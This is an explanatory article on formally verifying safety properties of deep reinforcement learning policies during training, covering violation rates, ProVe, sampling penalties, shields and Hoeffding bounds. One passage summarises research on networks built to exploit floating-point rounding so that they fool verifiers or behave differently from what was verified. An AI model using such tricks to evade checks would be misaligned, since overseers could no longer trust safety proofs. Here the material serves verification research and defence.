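# Formal verification of safety properties while a deep reinforcement learning agent is training

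## Reinforcement learning, safety properties and what can be checked during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many repetitions the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers, not only in the cases tested. Engineers normally apply it to a finished design. Applying it during training is harder because the network keeps changing, but it is also attractive because a half-trained agent is the most likely to do damage.

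The danger comes mostly from exploration. A learning agent divides its time between exploration, where it tries new actions to gather information, and exploitation, where it uses the actions that have worked best so far. A robot that has never driven into a wall has no data to teach it to avoid walls. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent can also act unsafely during exploitation, because the best action it knows may be unsafe. Penalizing unsafe actions during learning makes them rarer but does not rule them out.

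### The environment, the policy and a small robot

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. As Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent does not normally know P. It sees only the transitions that its own actions produce, which makes it hard to prove anything about what the environment will do next.

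A policy maps what the agent observes to an action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the expected discounted return, E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t and γ makes later rewards count for less.

*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives the example of a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. The robot's network has seven inputs. Five are readings from distance sensors, x₀ to x₄, where x₂ points straight ahead and small values mean that something is close. The other two, x₅ and x₆, give the distance and heading of the target. The network has three outputs, scores for driving forward (y₀), turning left (y₁) and turning right (y₂). In the simplest reading, the robot takes the action with the highest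 score.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training such a network, runs the current policy for a while and then adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It keeps each adjustment small because experience collected with the old policy is a poor guide to a very different one.

### Costs, and constraints on average cost

The usual way to bring safety into training is a second signal beside the reward. This cost, C(s, a), is normally 1 when an action leads to an unsafe event such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The trainer can subtract it from the reward as a penalty, or can treat it as a separate budget. The budget version is the constrained MDP:

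maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The designer picks the threshold d. Many algorithms solve the problem by subtracting λ times the excess cost from the objective. The multiplier λ grows while the expected cost is above d and shrinks towards zero once it is below. Goodall and colleagues warn that agents trained this way often break the constraint during training, as their weights move back and forth between permitted and forbidden policies.

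Even a policy that meets the constraint exactly can still be unsafe on a given run, because the constraint bounds an average. With no discount and d set to 0.1, a policy that collides once in every ten runs meets the constraint, and so does one that collides ten times in a single run out of a hundred. Discounting loosens the constraint further. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the total, so a policy can lower its discounted cost by colliding later. In one simulated comparison by Marzari and colleagues, the cost counted collisions, and the constrained agent had a threshold of 5 in one arena and 12 in another. It met both thresholds but was not collision-free. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) observe in *SMC-ES* that the prominent constrained algorithms were not designed to enforce zero violations.

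In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) point out another weakness of a 0-or-1 cost. It marks the state in which the robot crashed but gives no information about nearby states, where the same action would have been just as bad. The agent therefore has to visit many unsafe states before it can estimate where the danger is.

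### Two forms of safety property

A safety property states precisely that something bad never happens. Formally, a property is a safety property if a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to prove any violation. "The robot never collides" is a safety property because the run up to the first collision proves the violation. "The robot eventually reaches its target" is not, because a robot that has wandered for an hour might still arrive. Adding a deadline for the arrival makes it a safety property.

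Properties of this kind concern a whole run. Given a set of starting states X₀ and a set of unsafe states, the state sₜ must lie outside the unsafe set at every step t ≥ 0, for every s₀ in X₀. Where chance plays a part and absolute safety is unattainable, the designer can instead require that the probability of a run with no violation be at least 1 − ε. This limits how often runs violate the property, whereas a limit on expected cost can allow a very bad run if enough other runs are clean.

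The other form concerns one decision of the network. It has a pre-condition, which is the set of inputs that the property covers, and a post-condition, which is what the output must satisfy for every input in that set. For the small robot, the rule "obstacle ahead, so do not go forward" has this pre-condition in the 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues:

- x₂ in [0, 0.05]: something is directly ahead, closer than the distance the robot needs at full speed
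- x₁ and x₃ in [0.03, 0.08]: the obstacle also fills the two neighbouring sensors
- x₀ and x₄ in [0.95, 1]: both sides are clear
- x₅ and x₆ in [−1, 1]: the target may be anywhere

These intervals describe a box in seven dimensions, and the property applies to every point inside it.

The post-condition needs more care than it often gets. Since the robot takes the action with the highest score, "do not go forward" means that some other action must score higher than forward:

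max(y₁, y₂) > y₀

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the condition this way for a robot of the same kind. The 2023 paper has y₀ < y₁, y₂ instead, and Marchesini and colleagues print the same inequality in general form. Read literally, it requires going forward to have the lowest score. If the scores are y₀ = 2, y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 1, the robot safely turns left, but the printed condition fails because turning right scores below going forward. A verifier that applied the formula literally would therefore report a violation that did not occur.

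In Marchesini and colleagues' work, at least, the error is only in the notation. Their algorithm subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score and counts a violation only if the largest difference is zero or less, which happens exactly when no other action scores higher than the forbidden one. In their worked example, the forbidden action scores 3 and the others score 1 and 2. The differences are 0, −2 and −1, so the algorithm correctly records a violation.

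A proof about which action scores highest does not cover the actions that PPO takes during training. While it learns, PPO draws actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, because otherwise it would explore very little. A robot whose network satisfies the property at some input may therefore still occasionally drive forward there. Marzari and colleagues use random choice for exploration and the highest-scoring action for evaluation, which is reasonable for judging what the network has learned.

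### How the two forms relate

Neither form of property implies the other. If a thin post stands directly in front of the robot, the middle sensor detects it but the neighbouring sensors miss it, so x₁ and x₃ are large and the input falls outside the box above. The network could therefore satisfy the property and still drive into the post. More properties would cover this case, but somebody has to think of them. Conversely, a network may choose forward at a point in the box that no real room could produce, which violates the property but causes no collision on any run.

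Checking a decision property requires only the network and the box, not a model of how the robot moves or what the obstacles do. A proof about runs has to follow the loop from action to next state and back to the network, so it needs the transition dynamics or a conservative approximation of them. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe methods for single decisions as more mature, but note that small errors can still add up to an unsafe outcome over a long run even when each decision looks robust by itself.

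### What a verifier can promise

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a property and tries to settle whether the property holds. It is sound if it never declares a property satisfied when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. For the robot, the verifier looks for a counterexample, which here is an input in the box with y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂). (Some papers call this unsafe condition the post-condition, which reverses the formula.)

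Testing the network on ten thousand random inputs from the box is useful but does not prove the property, because every sample may miss a small region of bad inputs. A sound method has to cover every point in the box. One way is to overestimate the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in the box. If the whole overestimate satisfies the post-condition, the property holds. If it does not, the violation may come from the network or only from the overestimate, and the method cannot determine which, so it is sound but not complete. Deciding every case exactly is NP-complete for common networks, and Marchesini and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive inside a training loop.

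Soundness also stops at the edge of the property. A flawless proof about the box above leaves the thin post exactly where it was.

### The next action, the snapshot and the update

During training, a verifier can check the agent's next action, its current policy, or the next update to that policy.

A shield checks each action the network chooses before it reaches the motors, and blocks or replaces any action that fails. For the robot, this means testing whether it could still avoid every unsafe state after driving forward once more. The test does not depend on how the network chose the action, so it works for untrained and trained policies alike and stays valid when the weights change. However, a shield needs a model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to that model, and that a shield does not protect against dangers the model leaves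 out. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) object that a shield also adds overhead because it has to run at every decision.

A policy snapshot is the network with its weights frozen at one moment of training. A verifier can analyse it like any finished network and may be able to prove that it never drives forward for any input in the box. The proof no longer applies after the next update, because the update changes the function the network computes. Suppose that at some input in the box the scores are 1.00 for forward, 1.02 for left and 0.40 for right, so the property holds there by a margin of 0.02. The next batch of experience comes from open floor, where going forward is right, and the training algorithm raises the forward score. Because the same weights serve all inputs, the forward score near the obstacle may also rise, to 1.05, and the robot would then drive into it. Even a small update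 can break the property, since the verifier established only that the margin was positive, not that it was large. The trainer can repeat the proof after every update, which takes more computation each time, or check at intervals and leave the policies in between without a guarantee.

One way around this is to verify the update itself, by proving that the property holds for every weight setting in a region and every input in the box. Training can then move the weights anywhere in that region without a new proof. This claim covers much more than one about a single snapshot, so it is harder to prove. Keeping the weights in the region also restricts learning, because the weights that would earn the most reward may lie outside it.

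### Safe exploration and safe deployment

Curcio and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which means avoiding failures while the agent learns, from safe deployment, which means that the final policy meets its specification before it is used. An agent can achieve either without the other. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated delivery drone without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as a shielded one, but only the shielded drone completed training without a violation. Conversely, an agent does not need to learn a rule that a shield enforces for it, so training without violations is no evidence that the network would behave well with the shield removed.

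Most verification of neural network policies is done for deployment. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes one example, a controller for a robotic endoscope that travels through the colon. The network takes a camera image reduced to sixteen brightness values and picks one of five steering actions. Training is constrained and takes place in a simulator, so no patient is at risk. The verifier runs only after training. It checks each candidate policy against four rules that forbid steering towards brightly lit areas, which suggest a nearby wall, and only policies without violations go forward.

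Much of the research on verification during training also trains agents entirely in simulators, where a crash harms nobody and preventing it has no safety value of its own. Marzari and colleagues trained their navigation policies in simulation before moving them to a real TurtleBot3, a small research robot. The case for checking during training is strongest when the agent learns on physical hardware, where exploratory mistakes can do real harm. It also applies to an agent that keeps learning after deployment, since its weights soon differ from the verified ones.

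Checking is useful even in a simulator because the result can serve as a training signal. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) estimate how much of a property's input region the policy gets wrong and penalise the agent accordingly. The penalty therefore reflects a whole neighbourhood of dangerous states, not only the one in which the agent crashed. Soundness matters less for this purpose because a rough estimate can still improve the policy, although it cannot certify that the final policy is safe.

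The word "online" in that title often causes confusion because researchers use it in two ways. In that paper and the 2023 navigation paper, an online property is one that the training process generates from the agent's own experience, rather than one that an engineer writes in advance. A trainer may collect these properties in a simulator and never use them on a moving robot. Corsi and colleagues call a shield an online component because it checks each decision while the system runs, even if an engineer wrote the rules it enforces years earlier.

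## Verifying one frozen policy network

A policy snapshot is the easiest thing to verify during training because the network does not change while the verifier runs. But a verifier usually returns either a proof or a single counterexample, which is often too little information for training. A rule such as "if an obstacle is close on the left, do not turn left" covers so many inputs that nearly every network violates it somewhere. The verifier then returns the same verdict for a network that violates the rule on a small fraction of those inputs as for one that always turns into the obstacle.

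Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli describe ProVe, a verifier that can distinguish between these networks, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). ProVe computes the violation rate, the share of the region on which the policy picks the forbidden action.

### Intervals, comparisons and splits

ProVe starts with the property's box, which gives one interval for each input, and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron's value lies between l and u, and the next neuron multiplies it by a weight w. A negative weight swaps the two ends, so the product lies between these bounds:

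lower = max(w, 0)·l + min(w, 0)·u
upper = max(w, 0)·u + min(w, 0)·l

ProVe adds up these contributions and the bias, then applies the activation function to both ends of the resulting interval. This works for any activation function that never decreases, the most common being ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. At the last layer, each action has an interval that contains every score it can receive for inputs in the box.

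ProVe then compares the intervals. If forward is the forbidden action, there are three possible results:

- The whole box is safe if some other action's lower bound is above forward's upper bound.
- The whole box is a violation if forward's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all other actions.
- Otherwise the intervals overlap and the result is inconclusive. ProVe cuts the box in two along one input and repeats the calculation on each part.

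A network with one input shows why splitting the input range helps. Let x lie in [0, 1], with scores y₀ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) and y₁ = 1.6, and let the property be y₀ < y₁. The property holds because y₀ is always 1. Interval propagation gives [0, 1] for each ReLU term and therefore [0, 2] for y₀, which contains 1.6, so it can't prove the property. This range is too wide because the method bounds each term separately, although one term is small whenever the other is large. After a split at 0.5, the terms lie in [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] on the left half, and these ranges swap on the right half. Both halves give [0.5, 1.5] for y₀, which is entirely below 1.6 and so proves the property.

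If y₁ is replaced with 4x, the policy violates the property for x up to 0.25, so the violation rate is a quarter of the region. After four rounds of halving, ProVe's method has marked [0, 0.1875] as violating and [0.3125, 1] as safe. The strip between them, an eighth of the region, is undecided. Each further round halves that strip, but the two pieces that touch 0.25 always remain undecided because the two scores are equal at that point.

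The number of pieces needed depends on how close the scores are. In this example, a piece of width w gives the interval [1 − w, 1 + w] for y₀, so proving y₀ < 1.1 by halving takes 16 pieces. If a network with five inputs needed 16 pieces along each of them, there would be more than one million boxes. The overestimate can also be very large before any splitting. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) gives an example in which the true output range was about 0.0091 wide, but the established verifier Neurify returned a range 11 wide for the full input region.

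The user chooses the resolution ε at which ProVe stops splitting. For a wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues set it to the precision of the laser scanner. As printed, their splitting rule leaves a gap at each cut. With ε = 0.01, for example, it divides [0, 1] into [0, 0.49] and [0.51, 1] and never examines the inputs in between. A violation rate of zero therefore applies only to inputs at that resolution and does not prove that the property holds at every point in the box.

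Because the pieces are independent, a graphics processor can handle many at once. Corsi and colleagues compared ProVe with Neurify on 15 properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose small networks are the field's standard benchmark. They report a total of 1,163 seconds for ProVe and 25,527 for Neurify. One property accounts for three quarters of Neurify's time, and without it ProVe's advantage falls from 22-fold to about 7.5-fold. ProVe was slower than Neurify on several easy properties. It is also much slower than plain sampling, so the trainers in the next case use sampling instead.

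### What the violation rate reveals

Corsi and colleagues selected six collision-avoidance networks that had all reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates on two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. They compared each network's choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous encounters. The estimated collision rate fell steadily with the violation rate, from 14.21% for the network with a violation rate near 50% to 0.72% for the one near 5%. Six hand-picked networks are not enough to establish a general law, but reward alone could not have revealed these differences.

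They also followed the rate during training on two robot tasks. Early policies looked surprisingly safe because an agent that has learned nothing tends to stay where it is. Later, safety rose with the success rate. Towards the end, safety became unstable and fell overall as the agents found shorter and riskier paths. A trainer who watched only the success rate would have missed this decline.

The violation rate measures the share of the input region where the policy fails, not the probability of an accident. If a robot spends half its time in the 1% of the region where its policy fails, the violation rate is 1%, but the robot makes the forbidden choice half the time. Corsi and colleagues are therefore wrong in general to call the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, although in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent rarely met the violating inputs.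 They are more careful in their 2020 paper, where they note that states are not equally likely and that the rate does not measure the true probability of a violation.

### Finding one violation and counting them all

Splitting can take exponentially long, and a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has any violating input is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked with one run of the network, but finding one is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a violation or rule it out. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Good verifiers rule out huge numbers of them at once, yet no known method avoids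 exponential time in the worst case.

Computing an exact violation rate is harder still. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) round the inputs to a finite grid and define the problem as counting the grid points that violate the property. They prove that this is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Their exact method uses a verifier to look for a violating point in the box. If there is none, the box adds nothing to the count. If there is one, the verifier looks for a safe point, and if there is no safe point, the whole box counts as violating. If the box contains both, the method splits it, and each part may need two more runs of an already slow verifier.

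On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took three to four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

The same paper offers a randomized alternative, CountingProVe. It samples some violating points, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, keeps one side at random and repeats until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ to estimate the total, then divides by a safety factor 2^β so that the estimate tends to be too low. By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the true rate with probability below 2^(−β). The algorithm takes the lowest of t independent runs, which is too high only if every run was, so the probability of an overestimate is below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is less than 1%. Running the same procedure on safe points gives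 an upper bound on the violation rate. For one of the five-input networks that the exact method could not handle, CountingProVe placed the violation rate between 8.42% and 13.2% in about two hours. At that speed, it is useful for comparing finished networks but far too slow to run after every training update.

### Listing safe regions by sampling

A count also does not show where the violations are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, give up certainty to find them quickly. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, keeps ProVe's splitting but replaces interval propagation with sampling. It first adds an output that computes the difference between the two scores of interest, which is negative when there is a violation. It then runs the network on n random inputs from a box. It lists the box as safe if every difference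 is zero or more, and as unsafe if every difference is negative. Otherwise, it splits the box.

The guarantee comes from a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Suppose that more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the property. The chance that one random input misses the violating part is then less than R, and the chance that all n inputs miss it is less than Rⁿ. So if all n inputs are safe, the algorithm can state with confidence

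α = 1 − Rⁿ

that at least a fraction R of the box is safe. For R = 0.99 and α = 0.99, it needs 459 samples. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

The confidence level applies to a single box, but a run may examine thousands. To be 99% confident about 1,000 boxes together, the algorithm needs 1,146 samples in each, so this correction adds little computation. A more basic weakness is that a box on the safe list may still contain violations in up to 1% of its volume, and the samples don't show where.

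The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares this approach with exact enumeration and with PREMAP, which encloses regions using linear bounds. The table's first task is vertical collision avoidance for aircraft, and its second is steering an aircraft back into formation. Here the methods list unsafe regions, so coverage is the share of all unsafe inputs that they found.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
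|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Formation rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |

Sampling is fastest in both tasks, but four minutes for one snapshot is still a long time if training produces a new one every few seconds.

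### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers that give a yes-or-no answer have improved greatly since 2017. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds each output with linear functions of the inputs rather than fixed numbers. This makes the split in the first example above unnecessary, because both ReLU terms receive non-negative values on [0, 1] and pass them on unchanged, so the tool can add x and 1 − x and get exactly 1. When a neuron could be on or off depending on the input, the tool encloses the ReLU between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bound. If that is not enough, it treats the "on" and "off" cases separately. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, relies more on logical search through such cases. It is sound and complete, but the survey found that exact solvers fall behind bound propagation as the number of queries about a policy grows.

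*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of verification tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. Marabou did not enter. The top two tools and third-placed PyRAT solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first attempted these problems, some runs took days and others never finished.

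Policy networks are small compared with the networks in this competition. A policy with seven inputs, three outputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a common choice for PPO, has 4,867 weights and biases. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000, and the competition's image classifiers have millions. However, the problems for large image networks usually involve tiny changes to one picture, while several inputs may vary over their whole range in a rule for a robot. Policies that read camera images combine large networks with many inputs.

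The other difficulty is repetition. Checking ten properties after each of 1,000 training updates creates 10,000 verification problems. At ten seconds each, solving them sequentially would take about 28 hours.

Even when a verifier's algorithm is sound, bugs in the program that implements it can also produce wrong answers. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for alpha-beta-CROWN in the main track and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

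### What a pass covers

A passed check covers the decisions that one snapshot of the network makes within one box of inputs, but not what happens after those decisions. In the ACAS Xu comparison by Corsi and colleagues, a network that satisfied all 15 standard properties still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, almost as high as that of the best network trained without those properties.

A failed check can be just as hard to interpret, but clean test runs are no reason to dismiss it. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to avoid obstacles in a simple simulation and examined the five best. None collided in 100 trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In a further evaluation, the same policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. A policy that collides in 0.33% of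 trials has about a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so 100 trials were too few to detect such low rates reliably.

### Proofs and rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that controls the robot.

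Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to construct images that fooled networks a verifier had declared robust. They conclude that a verifier which does not model rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. A verifier can protect its own calculation by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because it bounds the exact output, whereas the deployed network may add numbers in a different order or at a different precision. They built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

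This threat is less serious for a policy in training, because somebody has to design such a detector and there is no evident reason ordinary training would produce one. The realistic danger is a property that holds by a margin smaller than the rounding error. A trainer can guard against this by proving that the best permitted action scores higher than the forbidden one by some δ larger than any expected error. This margin does not stop a deliberate attack, because large weights can amplify a rounding error to any size.

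For a more thorough remedy, Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the exact arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed program, or avoiding floating-point numbers by using networks with quantized weights and activations. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues argue that covering the deployed arithmetic properly is computationally much harder. The competition has also tightened its rules. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if running the network on a specified version of the reference software produces an exact violation of the property. The organisers accept that borderline cases could give different results on other software.

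### Using the unsafe regions after training

A map of unsafe regions is useful even if the policy fails its check. Corsi, Amir and colleagues use one to decide when a shield needs to run. ε-ProVe divides the inputs into apparently safe and unsafe boxes, then Marabou checks the apparently safe ones and moves any that fail to the unsafe list. The shield runs only when the current input falls in an unsafe box. In a simulated world with obstacles, a permanent shield made each run 31 to 40 times slower. The selective shield was active 29% to 45% of the time and made each run 13 to 22 times slower. The Marabou step took roughly two hours per policy on a computing cluster, so it would be impractical after every update. Corsi and colleagues skipped it in their second task, robot navigation, so the guarantee there is only statistical.

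Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, use the regions to build a control barrier function. This function assigns each state a number that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. A controller keeps the system safe by never letting the number fall below zero. They remove the unsafe regions that ε-ProVe finds from the safe set and correct any action that would take the system outside the remaining set. In a simulation of a water-monitoring drone, this reduced the collision rate of a PPO policy from 11.2% to zero and raised its success rate from 84.2% to 87.0%. The safe set still depends on sampling, so it may contain small unsafe regions that the enumeration missed.

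## Penalising the agent for violations estimated by sampling

An algorithm that responds to violations during training has to measure them in well under a second. Marchesini and colleagues do this by sampling. They draw random inputs from a property's region, find the share for which the current policy picks the forbidden action, and subtract that share from the agent's reward. In 2025, Marzari and colleagues extended this work with an error bound, comparisons with more algorithms, and properties built from the agent's own collisions.

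### Why a 0-or-1 cost teaches slowly

A 0-or-1 cost gives no information about the states near a crash, so a typical constrained algorithm trains a second network to predict the future cost from each state. Each collision gives that network only one example, with one arrangement of obstacles and one direction to the target. Marchesini and colleagues add that the predictions are often inaccurate, which can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy.

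The trainer can feed the policy network any sensor readings, without moving the robot, and see which action scores highest. A property specifies which readings to try and which action to avoid. In the 2023 experiments, the robot has 11 distance sensors, and the property "obstacle ahead, so do not go forward" restricts only the middle one, to [0, 0.05]. The other ten readings can be anything in [0, 1], and the target's distance and heading can be anything in [−1, 1]. After one collision, the trainer can therefore test the policy with thousands of different surroundings and targets.

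The shape of this box affects how well the agent learns. Marchesini and colleagues also tried boxes with a small fixed width around every input, so that the target position barely varied. Agents trained with the wider boxes performed better, but even the fixed-width boxes worked better than an ordinary collision penalty.

### How the penalty works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find every property whose box contains the current state.
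2. Draw m random points from each of those boxes.
3. Run all the points through the policy network, and count a violation wherever no other action scores higher than the forbidden one.
4. Divide the count by m times the number of properties.

The penalty is a number between 0 and 1, which the trainer subtracts from the reward. Reaching a target earns a reward of 1, so the largest possible penalty cancels that reward.

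The paper's example has one sampled point, where the actions score 3, 1 and 2. The first action scores highest but is forbidden, so the point is a violation and the penalty is 1. Marzari's thesis, which incorporates the 2025 article, gives an example with two sampled points. At the first point, the scores are 1, 3 and 2, and the robot safely picks the second action. At the second, they are 4, 2 and 3, and the robot picks the forbidden first action. One of the two points is a violation, so the penalty is 0.5.

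Dividing by the number of properties can understate a serious failure. If the state lies in the boxes of three properties, and the policy always violates one but never the other two, the penalty is only 1/3.

Marzari and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that the calculation runs after each collision. The penalty is therefore as rare as the 0-or-1 cost, because the agent still has to crash to receive it, but its size varies. An ordinary collision penalty always subtracts 1, whereas the sampled penalty subtracts nearly 1 if the policy would drive forward almost anywhere in the box, and only 0.02 if it would do so at 2% of the points. As the policy improves, the penalty for each remaining collision gets smaller.

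A smaller penalty might therefore have worked just as well without any sampling. The thesis contains some evidence against this, because the agents behaved less safely when the researchers lowered the fixed collision penalty below 1. A more direct test would compare the method with a collision penalty that shrinks at the same pace but does not depend on the network's decisions.

PPO treats the penalty as part of the reward and makes the actions that led to it less probable, but it does not adjust the weights to correct the network's decisions at the sampled points. Whether the policy improves across the rest of the box depends on how the network generalises.

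The penalty can also fail to match the agent's behaviour. Marzari's formula defines the penalty as the average probability of drawing the forbidden action, but his algorithm counts only the highest-scoring action. Suppose driving forward is forbidden and, throughout the box, the policy drives forward with probability 40%, turns left with 41% and turns right with 19%. The algorithm records no violations, although the robot would drive forward 40% of the time during training.

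### Speed and accuracy

Marchesini and colleagues compared the estimate with ProVe's result. They took ten policy snapshots from random moments of training and measured three properties on each.

| Forbidden action | ProVe | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, obstacle ahead | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.17% |
| Left, obstacle on the left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.65% |
| Right, obstacle on the right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.68% |
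| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.17% |
| Mean time | 2 min 37 s | 0.053 s | 0.060 s |

With 10,000 samples, the mean differs from ProVe's result by 0.36 percentage points. The paper reports this gap as 0.47%, which is its share of ProVe's result. Sampling is about 2,600 times faster than ProVe, and increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 adds only 13% to the time because the hardware processes many inputs at once. A training run of 600,000 steps with 20 collisions per 1,000 steps would need 12,000 measurements, which would take 12 minutes by sampling and about three weeks with ProVe.

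Every estimate in the table is below ProVe's figure, although random errors should fall on both sides. If each estimate used 10,000 fresh samples, chance would typically shift the mean by less than 0.1 points. Most of the gap therefore probably has another cause, perhaps the finite resolution at which ProVe stops splitting.

The violation share was also easy to estimate in this comparison, because it was large: these snapshots chose the forbidden action in about three quarters of the region. Averaging over ten snapshots lets individual errors cancel, so the good result for 100 samples does not show that 100 are enough for one snapshot.

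### What the sample can guarantee

Let p be the true share of the region that violates the property and p̂ the share found among m independent random points. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by h or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ h) ≤ 2·exp(−2mh²)

For m = 10,000 samples, the right-hand side equals 5% when h is about 0.014, so the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share with at least 95% confidence. With 100 samples, the margin is almost 14 points.

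The 2025 work uses a different inequality, the Chernoff bound, which limits the relative error. Let X be the number of violations in the sample, with an expected value of mp. For any t between 0 and 1,

Pr(|X − mp| ≥ t·mp) ≤ 2·exp(−mp·t²/3)

Marzari sets t = h/p, which turns the exponent into −mh²/(3p), and then replaces p by its largest possible value, 1. For an error probability of at most q, this gives

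m ≥ (3/h²)·ln(2/q)

The published bound gives a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence with about 6,360 samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with only 1,060. With 10,000 samples at the same confidence level, the margin is 4.0 points under the published bound and 1.6 under Hoeffding's inequality.

The published proof also has a small gap. The inequality requires t < 1, so it applies only when p > h. It doesn't cover a policy that violates the property on 1% of the region when the margin is 5 percentage points, which is the kind of policy a trainer wants. The conclusion still holds because Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter result without this restriction.

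Both bounds apply to a single estimate, but a training run produces thousands. For 95% confidence that all 12,000 estimates in the example above are within the margin of error, the margin has to widen from 1.4 to about 2.6 percentage points. This is still precise enough for a penalty, because an error of 0.026 is small compared with the reward of 1 for reaching a target.

Sampling is much less useful for certifying that a policy is safe. If all 10,000 samples are safe, the trainer can be 95% confident only that violations fill no more than about 0.03% of the region, by the same calculation that ε-ProVe applies to its boxes. If only one input in a million is unsafe, finding at least one violation with 95% probability takes about three million samples. Marzari acknowledges that the method becomes inefficient when the true share of violations is extremely small, and attributes this to the difficulty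 of the counting problem itself.

### Navigation with fixed and moving obstacles

In the 2023 experiments, a simulated TurtleBot3 had to reach random targets in a 4 m by 4 m arena within 500 steps. Its reward depended on progress towards the target, with a small deduction for each step. A collision ended the attempt in some arenas, while in others the robot could pass through obstacles and only received a collision signal. The arenas with passable obstacles are a harder test of the penalty, because an agent can earn more reward by taking a short cut through an obstacle.

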